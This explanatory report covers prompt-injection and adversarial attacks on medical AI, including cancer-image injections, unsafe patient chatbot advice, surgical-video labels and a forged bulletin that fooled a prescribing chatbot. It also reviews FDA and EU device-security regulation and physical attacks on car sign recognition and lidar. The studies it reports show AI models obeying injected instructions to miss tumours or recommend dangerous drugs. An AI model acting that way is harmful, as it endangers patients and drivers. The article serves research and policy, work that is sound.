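| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The left-hand column is reason enough not to let these models diagnose cancer. They were commercial general-purpose products, not medical devices, and a doctor looking at the same images should have seen the tumours. Whether the doctor would also see the instruction depends on how the attacker wrote it. Faint or tiny text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models, and Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of the cancers when the attacker used it.

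The attacker did not need access to the model, only to an image or message before it reached the model. For example, a patient's scans often reach a hospital on a disc from an outside radiologist. An instruction to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. It did not help the other three models, and neither did a second copy of the model acting as supervisor.

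Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have no doctor checking the answer. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested that situation in a *JAMA Network Open* study of December 2025, which *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* describes. They scripted 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Half contained an injected instruction that either used details of the patient's case to make bad advice look reasonable or cited invented studies and guidelines.

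The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, or 94.4%. These recommendations ranged from a herbal remedy in place of a diabetes treatment to drugs that can damage a fetus, and the rate was still 91.7% in the most dangerous group. Claude 3 Haiku gave the unsafe recommendation in 30 of 36 conversations, but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide for a pregnant woman. The unsafe advice persisted into the follow-up in 69.4% of cases. Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), a press release from the hospital where two of the researchers work, puts the rate of persistence above 80% for all three models, but it was 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku.

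The press release also leads with results from larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. These fifteen runs covered a single scenario. A model that failed only 60% of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in thirteen tries, so the results show that the attack is possible but give little idea of how often it works.

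The test of the larger models added the hidden text to the patient's message after the patient had written it, as a malicious browser extension might do. The patient would see nothing odd. But anyone who controls the browser could rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen. The attack makes more sense for someone who can plant text in a web page or a clinical note but can't change what the screen shows.

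#### Video from the operating theatre

In the most thorough experiment of 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues showed four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*). The models' tasks included finding bleeding, polyps or a sponge left in the abdomen. The researchers then added a false statement to the question, or a false status label to the corner of the video. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

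| Model | No attack | False statement in the question | False label throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

A label in a single frame did less harm, though GPT-o4-mini-high still dropped to 44% or lower. To find out where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, the models described the blood incorrectly, especially its flow and amount. Asking for these descriptions first helped Qwen 2.5-VL but made GPT-o4-mini-high worse.

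A surgeon might not notice the false label, even in plain view, because surgical screens are full of readouts. When the researchers disguised the false text as one of these readouts, GPT-o4-mini-high found the bleeding in five of the ten clips that showed it, down from eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a person watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard. That seems right for a missing sponge, since a team might leave the counting to the software, but it is less convincing for bleeding, which the surgeon can also see.

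The attacker would have to get between the camera and the model, for example by breaking into the network that connects them. The models were commercial or free to download, but none was approved for clinical use. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests of this kind before such software goes on sale, which is a matter for bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### A chatbot that patients could use

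In January 2026 the security firm Mindgard ran the test that came closest to an attack on a medical service in operation. It tested the chatbot of Doctronic, a start-up with permission from the state of Utah to renew prescriptions by AI. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the researchers got the chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat vaccine conspiracy theories. They did this without special access, by typing in a forged regulatory bulletin that the chatbot treated as genuine.

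Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested the company's public chatbot, not the prescription pilot (The Next Web, *Utah let AI prescribe medicine*, 2026). Doctronic also told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text in one session doesn't authorise a prescription or affect other users, and that the pilot excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and changes to treatment.

This answer is good but incomplete. The pilot's limits on what the software may do are the kind of protection Vassilev and colleagues recommend, and they hold even if the chatbot accepts every forged bulletin it receives. But Mindgard's testers were deceiving a chatbot in their own conversation, and the reply doesn't address an outsider who plants text where another patient's chatbot will read it. It also offers little to someone who takes the public chatbot's advice without a prescription.

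### Evidence from real care

None of these tests involved a patient's treatment. Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that there was little evidence on how common prompt injection attacks are or what damage they do. Goh and colleagues, in October, called the clinical stakes of data poisoning "not theoretical", but supported this with the simulation by Alber and colleagues. Even the OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, is about the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

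A lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which more than 80% of the problems reported to the FDA about machine-learning devices came from missing or faulty incoming data. Such a report may not show whether somebody tampered with the data. In a study covered by EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, language models accepted false medical claims in 32% of prompts. One of the claims was bad advice in a discharge note, which either a careless doctor or a saboteur could have written.

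Sceptics argue that criminals don't need adversarial attacks. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, before there were deep-learning models to attack. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is a more direct way to make money than causing a wrong diagnosis. Criminals can also exploit ordinary security holes. Mitra and colleagues cite a count of 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, 160 of them with published methods of attack. Their own review judged 11 of 15 AI devices vulnerable to false data, without attacking any of them. One was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in images from a camera that comes with a Windows 7 computer. Someone who broke into that computer could hold the clinic to ransom and would have little reason to alter the images.

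The sceptics are probably right about outsiders who want money, but their objection is weaker for insiders. A dermatologist who bills for needless surgery needs the claim to be approved, and ransomware does not help with that. This fraud is easy because the checks are weak. If insurers use a model to check claims, deceiving the model becomes part of the fraud, as it did with ID.me's identity checks. Prompt injection has also made deception easier. Finlayson's team had to train a model to calculate their transfer attacks, whereas Clusmann's team needed only a sentence.

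The choice of defence should reflect this uncertainty. If adversarial training lowered a classifier's accuracy by two percentage points, a clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year would get about 200 more of them wrong in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. Hashing images in the camera or limiting what a chatbot may prescribe does not make diagnoses less accurate.

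## How the US Food and Drug Administration handles attacks on AI devices

A company that makes an AI device chooses its own defences, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges those defences before the device goes on sale. As of early December 2026, no FDA rule requires a company to test its model against adversarial examples. A reviewer can still ask for such a test, and one law firm that handles these applications reports that questions about attacks on AI have become much more common.

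### A statute, a guidance document and a draft

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act binds anyone who applies to sell a "cyber device". Congress added it in December 2022, and it has covered applications since 29 March 2023. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Under FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port or Bluetooth is enough to meet the connection test, even if the maker never meant the device to go online.

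The maker of a cyber device must:

- give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches, as soon as possible for the most dangerous flaws
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components

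Section 524B doesn't mention AI or specify how much assurance is reasonable. FDA could add binding requirements by regulation but doesn't have to, and the detail comes from its guidance. The section doesn't apply to an AI device that FDA cleared before March 2023 until its maker changes it enough to need a new application.

The guidance, last revised in February 2026, is advisory, so makers may meet the legal requirements in other ways. FDA recommends that makers write a threat model (an account of who might attack the device and how), assess the risks, test the defences and submit the results. Its reasoning suits adversarial attacks well. FDA says past data can't show how likely an attack is, so makers should assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. An occasional glitch in normal use may be tolerable, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it continuously. FDA also warns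 makers not to rely on error-detecting codes that catch random noise, because these don't stop someone who alters data on purpose.

Yet the guidance mentions AI only once, where it applies its general security aims to AI devices. Its examples of harm come from ordinary hacking, such as the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. That emphasis is reasonable because nobody has documented an adversarial attack on a patient's treatment.

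*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an FDA draft from January 2025 marked "Not for Implementation", lists seven threats to AI models, including data poisoning, evasion, model theft and leaks of training data. The list omits prompt injection, but FDA presents the seven threats only as examples. To counter evasion, FDA suggests that device makers consider adversarial training and check that inputs match expected patterns. Makers who use adversarial training should also explain how they manage any loss of accuracy.

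The draft sets two minimum tests for AI devices: fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected data, and penetration testing, in which people try to break in. A maker can do both without testing the device against adversarial examples.

### An X-ray tool goes through review

Suppose a company has built software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every image, so the main danger is delay. If 40 images are waiting and each takes three minutes to read, the patient at the bottom of the list waits two hours for an answer. An attacker could make the tool miss one patient's collapsed lung, or make it mark every image as urgent, so the ranking would be useless.

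Such tools usually reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The X-ray tool is a cyber device because it runs on the hospital's network, and it would still be one if it ran on a separate workstation with a USB port.

#### The threat model

FDA recommends that device makers assume hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop and replay data on them. Such an attacker could change an X-ray on its way to the AI tool. A company that follows this advice will probably have the scanner sign each file so that the tool can reject altered ones. Signing is similar to the hash that Finlayson's team preferred and has the same limit. FDA warns that cryptography can verify that data is unchanged but not that it is valid.

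The threat model also largely decides whether anyone tests for evasion. FDA asks for evidence that the maker's defences work against the threats in its own model. If the company lists evasion, it has to show that its defence works, and the obvious way is to attack the model. If it leaves evasion out, the other recommended tests are unlikely to make up for the omission:

| Test | What the testers do | Would it reveal an evasion weakness? |
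|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | Look for programming errors and built-in passwords | No, because the weakness is in the weights |
| Vulnerability scan | Check the product for flaws that are already known | Unlikely, because scans look for flaws in ordinary software |
| Fuzz test | Feed in malformed or unexpected data | Almost never |
| Penetration test | Try to break into the product | Only if the testers also attack the model |
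| Clinical performance study | Measure accuracy on real patients' images | No, because nobody has tampered with the images |

Fuzz testing would probably miss an adversarial X-ray, although a maker could argue that the X-ray counts as "unexpected data" and is therefore covered. Fuzz testers typically generate inputs at random or by damaging valid files, and random changes rarely produce the failure an attacker can calculate, as the cat classifier example shows. An adversarial X-ray is also a valid file with every pixel in the normal range, so a check for malformed inputs would accept it.

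Penetration testing is more promising. The FDA wants the report to state who the testers were, how independent they were, what they tested and which methods they used. A reviewer can therefore see whether anyone attacked the model and, if not, ask why.

#### The clinical evidence and the public summary

The FDA's draft goes into far more detail on ordinary accuracy. In it, the agency suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and type of equipment. These breakdowns show whether the X-ray tool works worse on one hospital's scanner, but not how someone could attack it.

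The public would learn even less. The draft includes a sample summary for an invented device that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The summary gives the device's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) for each racial and age group, each of five hospital sites and each of four recording machines. Its only cybersecurity information is that the maker tested the device and provided documentation as FDA recommends. A hospital using such summaries to choose between two devices could compare their accuracy for patients over 79 but not their resistance to attack.

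#### Equivalence

Under the 510(k) route, the FDA compares a new device with an existing one, called its predicate. If the predicate is also a neural network, it is almost certainly vulnerable to adversarial examples too, so the new device's vulnerability may not look like an added risk.

FDA has a way around this. Its 2026 guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to counter a recently identified threat. FDA might ask for more data and would probably refuse clearance if the response were inadequate. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to a new evasion attack. But the company could reply that the threat is not recent, because researchers have known about adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013.

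#### Changes after clearance

If researchers publish an attack that works on the tool after FDA clears it, the manufacturer's duty to fix it is unclear. Section 524B requires patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, but FDA describes a patch as a change to the device's code. The fix would probably be retraining, which changes the model's weights and may leave the code unchanged. The sensible reading is that changes to weights count as patches, because otherwise the requirement would not cover the part of the product that makes the decisions. FDA could settle the question with a brief clarification.

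A more troubling passage lists changes that FDA considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's architecture, structure and connectivity alone. That judgment is reasonable for conventional software, such as a new formula for averaging heart rates, but the description also covers retraining a neural network on new data, which is when poisoned data or a backdoor could get in. If such a change needs a new submission, the maker can send a short account of critical vulnerabilities instead of the full security file. FDA reserves the right to consider known concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer who knows machine learning can still ask where the new data came from.

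### What reviewers ask in practice

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including some on data poisoning, data management and access to personal data. The law firm says companies are often surprised to get these questions about products that don't connect to the internet, such as one with a single USB port. FDA interprets section 524B to mean that a product with a USB port is able to connect to the internet, so some of these companies have probably misjudged which rules apply to them.

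This is one firm's impression, without counts, and companies with easy applications may never need a lawyer. It does fit an earlier complaint, reported in Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, that lengthy requests for more information surprised makers of AI devices before the 2025 draft, when FDA had said little about what an application should contain.

If Hogan Lovells is right, FDA reviewers are already asking about topics covered in a draft that they are not supposed to apply yet. They have the authority to ask because the statute requires reasonable assurance of security, and a poisoned model isn't secure. But makers then learn what FDA expects through private correspondence. Two companies with similar X-ray tools could face different questions, and an outsider could not tell whether either had tested for evasion.

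The agency has also recognised *CR515:2025*, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US body that writes standards for medical devices. Recognition means makers can cite the report in their applications, but they don't have to use it. The report describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices over the life of the algorithm, including poisoning of data or models, evasion, attacks that extract training data, tampering with a model's output, and compromised machine-learning libraries. It also gives advice on threat modelling and on linking each risk to patient safety.

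Under FDA's approach, the tests follow from the threat model, so a list of threats can affect what gets tested. If the X-ray company works through CR515, it has to consider evasion and either test its defence or explain why it doesn't need to. A reviewer with the same list can notice what is missing. The AAMI report is therefore more likely to lead to evasion tests than the draft's minimum of fuzz and penetration testing.

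*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising the draft AI guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI. If FDA takes the full year, the AI draft will have been pending for more than two and a half years. Some of the draft's references are already out of date because it builds on the 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance, which FDA has since replaced twice.

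The most useful change would be to add an evasion test, with a description of the assumed attacker, to the minimum list. FDA wouldn't need to set a pass mark, since it already asks for accuracy in each patient group without one and relies on reviewers to judge whether a weak result matters for the device's intended use. A poor evasion score might be acceptable for the X-ray tool, since a radiologist reads every image, but not for software that decides alone which patients go home. Running a standard attack should cost little next to a clinical study at several hospitals, because makers already have the model's weights and a labelled set of test images. They could still fairly object to paying for a test against an attack that nobody has seen in a clinic.

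### The discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing between fixed answers, fits this process poorly. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are spreading while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. FDA states on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it has less standing than the draft on AI devices. The agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

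The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that summarises a leaflet would rank low on both, while software that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank high. FDA is also considering a competency assessment, which draws loosely on how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The device would first be tested on standardised benchmarks, and a real or simulated clinical evaluation would then confirm the results (National Law Review, 2026). After sale, the maker might have to monitor both its own product and the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which it built the product.

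*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) groups its 26 questions under five subjects: risk, competency, monitoring, files on foundation models, and agentic systems. Security is not one of them, though an attack could matter to all five, and each of the paper's main ideas would work less well against an attacker than against ordinary error.

Neither risk axis measures how many outsiders can give the model input. A program that summarises incoming letters for a doctor might rank low because it only informs, but it is an easy target for prompt injection because it reads text from strangers. A more independent device that takes readings only from its own sensor could rank higher and be much harder to attack.

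Benchmarks can also miss attacks. The poisoned models that Alber and colleagues trained matched clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, so they would have passed that part of a competency assessment. The comparison with clinicians also fails here. Medical boards don't test whether doctors can be deceived either, but a trick that fools one doctor won't fool every doctor in the country at once. If thousands of clinics use the same model, one hidden sentence might work in all of them.

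Monitoring would help most against attacks that are frequent or crude. It can detect when a model's answers change after a supplier's update, but it might never detect a backdoor that is rarely triggered.

#### Who answers for the underlying model

A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model may be unable to inspect the model. The paper raises the possibility of device master files, in which the model's developer would give the FDA information that device makers could rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective.

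That is the right division of responsibility, since only the device maker knows what its product will read and do. A master file could still help with security if the developer used it to record its prompt injection tests and their results. FDA's reviewers could then check them without the developer having to publish its methods.

#### The business response

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supported the two axes in its comments but complained that FDA had given no consistent way to place a device on either. The paper distinguishes "non-directive" from "action-directing" outputs, and notes that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive. The Chamber agreed but wanted positive criteria and worked examples. It also warned that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories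 instead of the risks.

The Chamber argues that the word "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, and that FDA should instead test the specific tasks a device has to perform safely, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. This approach is useful for security, perhaps more than the Chamber intended, because a list of tasks could easily include ignoring an instruction hidden in a referral letter. That task would fit awkwardly into an assessment modelled on medical training.

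The Chamber also asked the FDA not to treat a device as riskier merely because patients use it. It argued that the risk depends on whether adequate safeguards apply before the output influences a decision. But a patient at home often has no safeguard except their own judgement, so by the Chamber's own test many patient-facing tools would count as high-risk under attack.

### What the submission leaves out

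All the safeguards described so far depend on a company applying to sell a device, but much of the AI in American medicine comes into use without such an application.

#### Software that is not legally a device

Section 520(o) of the same act excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One is software that supports a health professional's decisions and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. For example, a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatments to a doctor, with reasons, may not count as a device. This exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray tool remains a device.

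The exclusion depends on the doctor being able to check the reasons for a recommendation, which is a good safeguard against honest mistakes. But prompt injection can also supply false reasons, like the invented studies in the *JAMA Network Open* experiment. A busy doctor who read them without looking up the references would find the recommendation more convincing.

The Chamber asked FDA to determine whether each function is a device before applying any risk framework, and not to base that decision on whether the function uses generative AI. This is a sound reading of the statute, because Congress defined devices by their purpose rather than their technology. It also means that FDA may never review some software that is highly exposed to attack.

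#### General chatbots

A product's intended use largely determines whether it is a device. A company that sells a general assistant, and doesn't promote it for diagnosis or treatment, can usually stay outside device law even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The prompt injection experiments on cancer images and patient conversations tested general commercial products of this kind, so the strongest evidence of weakness in medical AI concerns software that FDA has not reviewed as a medical device. In an executive summary on generative AI, FDA acknowledged "open questions" about how to regulate the products that may fall within its jurisdiction.

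#### Hospitals

FDA calls device security a shared responsibility of manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients, but section 524B places duties only on the company that submits the application. The hospital decides who can reach the X-ray tool over its network and whether to install patches. FDA can influence these decisions mainly through labelling, by asking the maker to explain in the instructions how to set up the device securely and what to do after an incident.

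A hospital that downloads a free language model for its own staff may have no manufacturer to rely on and no such instructions. The federal privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals to protect the integrity of health records as well as their secrecy, and altering a scan would violate that integrity. But a model downloaded with a backdoor could give wrong answers without anyone altering a record.

#### Incident reports

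Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. These categories describe what happened rather than why, so a report can identify an attack only if someone has discovered it.

A hypothetical screening device described by the FDA shows how hard it would be to detect an attack from error totals. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have Disease X. The device catches 168 of them, misses 32 and raises 136 false alarms. If an attacker made it miss three more, it would miss 35 in total. The number of misses typically varies by chance by about five in either direction from one group of 1,000 to the next, so three more would not raise suspicion.

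Investigators need better evidence about individual cases. The FDA recommends that devices log events such as failed logins, changes to settings and unusual network traffic, in a form investigators can use afterwards. An altered X-ray that arrives from the usual scanner by the usual route triggers none of these events. If the AI tool also stored each image exactly as it received it, with the model's version and output, an investigator could compare a suspicious image with the original in the hospital's archive. The comparison would reveal tampering on the way to the tool, but not at the scanner.

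### The EU's device law

When the FDA released the discussion paper, Michelle Tarver, who heads its device centre, called the planned approach "a potential model for regulators around the world" (FDA (2026)). The EU's text is more explicit about attacks, but American reviewers may be asking more pointed questions about them today.

Section 524B is more concrete about patches, disclosure and lists of components than EU medical device law, which sets a general duty to follow the state of the art. Neither mentions adversarial examples. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act does, and it becomes binding for medical devices in August 2028. The United States has no comparable rule in force or due to take effect on a fixed date.

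FDA's own staff review American applications, so they can raise a new concern, such as poisoning, with every applicant in a product area without a change in the law. In the EU, many separate notified bodies do this work, and their knowledge of adversarial testing is likely to vary. A harmonised standard would help them more than it would help FDA, because it would give them all the same list of threats.

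The EU will give buyers more information than FDA does, at least on paper. The instructions for use under Article 13 must cover robustness and cybersecurity, while FDA's sample summary has one sentence on security. A company that sells the X-ray tool in both the EU and the US will have to measure its robustness for European customers anyway. FDA could then ask for the same figures, and the company would find it hard to argue that the test is too burdensome.

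## Traffic-sign attacks tested on cars already on sale

The X-ray tool analyzes each image once, whereas a car films a road sign repeatedly as it approaches. How the car processes those images largely determines whether an attack on its sign recognition succeeds. Researchers took years to establish this because most of them attacked an image model alone rather than the whole car.

### From a stickered stop sign to a moving car

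The best-known adversarial example is a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, published at a major computer vision conference in 2018) describes stickers designed to make an image classifier mistake the sign for a different one. The classifier did so in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The vehicle only carried the camera, and the classifier was a research model.

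*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the sticker attack, raised an early objection. A classifier only has to name the sign in a picture already cropped to it, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. The team behind the stickers, which had shared its data with the critics, published a version in 2018 that fooled detectors too. It was still unclear whether such attacks worked on a commercial product.

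Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested one production car on a track in Israel's Negev desert. Working for the car-electronics company Harman, they used their own models to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs. They displayed the signs on a television in front of a camera at various angles, discarded the weak ones and printed a hand-picked selection of the rest at full size. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h. The alterations were in shades of grey that could pass for wear.

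The 40% figure is generous, because the team had thrown out the least promising signs and counted signs that froze the system for about a minute as successes. The team also tested only one unnamed car, so the results don't show how other cars would react.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They read signs with a camera and show them to the driver on a display. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack.

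The researchers used stickers meant to stop the car from detecting a sign at all. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the team used transfer attacks, calculating each of three published attacks on two publicly available detectors. With five functions to test, this made 30 combinations. The team tried each one three times, driving past a stop sign or a 25 mph sign at 5 mph on the top deck of a car park on sunny afternoons. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time.

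| Published attack | Transfer success rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attacks' original scores were poor predictors of how they performed on commercial cars. FTE had the highest score, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars tested. RP2, from the team behind the stickered stop sign, had the lowest score, but one version fooled a commercial car on every drive.

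Both successful attacks were on one car's stop-sign function. Two of the six attack set-ups hid the sign from it in all three drives, and the other four never did. The same car read every attacked speed-limit sign correctly. Wang and colleagues don't know why this function was easier to fool than the research models. They suggest the maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or may not yet have adopted newer designs.

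Three drives are too few to show that an attack never works. An attack that succeeds one time in three would fail all three drives in about 30% of tests, so some of the 28 failures may have been attacks that work occasionally. The team also had to rebuild the attacks from the papers because nobody had released the code, but the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models the attacks were designed for.

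The team's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023 is harder to accept. The team counted every car that five brands sold that year, including one brand it did not test, and assumed that one model's system represents its whole brand.

### What the car remembers

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a design they call spatial memorization. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past that spot. To test this, they stopped each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a sign it no longer detects within three seconds.

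To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every look the car takes on its approach. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. Let x be the chance that the attack works at any one look and m the number of looks, and suppose that the looks are independent:

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If a car looks ten times and each look is independent, an attack that hides a sign with a 90% chance per look has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of hiding it every time. An attack that fakes a sign with a 10% chance per look has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of working at least once. In a test on single images, the first attack would appear nine times as effective, but the second is more likely to fool the car.

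In practice the looks are not independent, because the sticker stays the same and the light changes little during the approach. If the 90% attack either succeeded on every look or failed on every look, it would still work 90% of the time, so its true success rate probably lies between 35% and 90%.

Speed also affects how often an attack works. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and in under four seconds at 30 mph. If it checks for signs once per second, the 90% attack hides the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at the lower speed and about two times in three at the higher. The low speed in the car park test therefore made the sign easier to detect, and the same stickers might work more often on a street.

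Memory of signs cannot fully explain why attacks failed. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them.

The researchers also used the formulas to rescore the published attacks, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model. RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. RP2 worked almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and a single stretch where the attack is weak is enough for a car to detect the sign.

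SIB's hiding version worked about three times as often as its faking version when measured frame by frame. But when the formulas took memory into account, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%.

A carmaker can't remove both risks by adjusting the memory. Suppose a car stored a sign only after detecting it in two consecutive looks. In the ten-look example, the faking attack's chance of success would drop from 65% to about 8%, but the hiding attack's would rise from 35% to about 92%. A regulator that tested only for fake signs would reward this change and miss the increased risk from hiding attacks.

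### Fake signs that drivers overlook

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried the easier task of faking a sign. They used an image generator to make posters that look like graffiti or logos to people but are detected as traffic signs. The posters made two commercial cars detect a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of drives, with ten drives for each scenario. In a simulator, a poster imitating a stop sign stopped the virtual car in all ten runs. Older attacks never stopped it, mainly, according to the researchers, because the car recognised those fake signs only when it was already close.

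The posters are less conspicuous than earlier ones, but they still stand out. Of 121 people who looked at the images, 21% thought they saw a real stop sign, which is low enough for the attacker, but only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

In the tests on the two real cars, an attack counted as successful if an experimenter in the back seat saw the false sign on a display. Ma and colleagues don't report that either car braked by itself. A driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on a motorway can ignore it. The danger is greater in a car that adjusts its own speed, because it could brake suddenly when the driver behind sees no reason for it to slow down.

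Defences against the posters trade accuracy on genuine signs for security, as defences for image classifiers generally do. One tool for spotting adversarial patches cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the sign detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

### Infrared light and lasers

Other researchers have made the alteration invisible. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a spinning infrared display mounted on a traffic sign. People see nothing unusual, but infrared-sensitive cameras, which some driver-assistance systems use at night, pick up a pattern that makes classifiers misread the sign. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it off. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) also reports high success rates with infrared, and proposes a detector for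 such attacks with an F1 score of up to 99%. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) instead describes patches placed along the edge of the sign.

These attacks were aimed at research models, and after the 28 failures on commercial cars, such results are weak evidence about vehicles.

Many driverless vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. An attacker can fire pulses at the lidar to add objects to its picture or remove them. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that tracks a moving vehicle and aims the laser automatically, and showed that it could attack a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. They tested hiding objects from a research vehicle with self-driving software only at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used a laser to distort a lidar-equipped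 robot's estimate of its own position. A car has little room for such an error because it is usually less than a metre from the lane markings.

Combining several sensors should help, since an attacker then has to deceive more than one. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few had examined the software that combines the sensors' data. They also list limited real-world testing as one of the field's gaps. Their own attack, which uses an infrared laser and false lidar signals to create a phantom object, has been demonstrated only in simulation.

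"SoK", or "systematization of knowledge", is a common label for review papers in computer security. Another such paper, *SoK* (2025), traces the effects of sensor attacks through to a crash. A laser that hides an object can cause a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar, the deception is nearly continuous, and the hidden object is close and moving. Each condition makes a crash less likely, and testing the lidar alone would not show whether any of them is met.

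### Printed instructions

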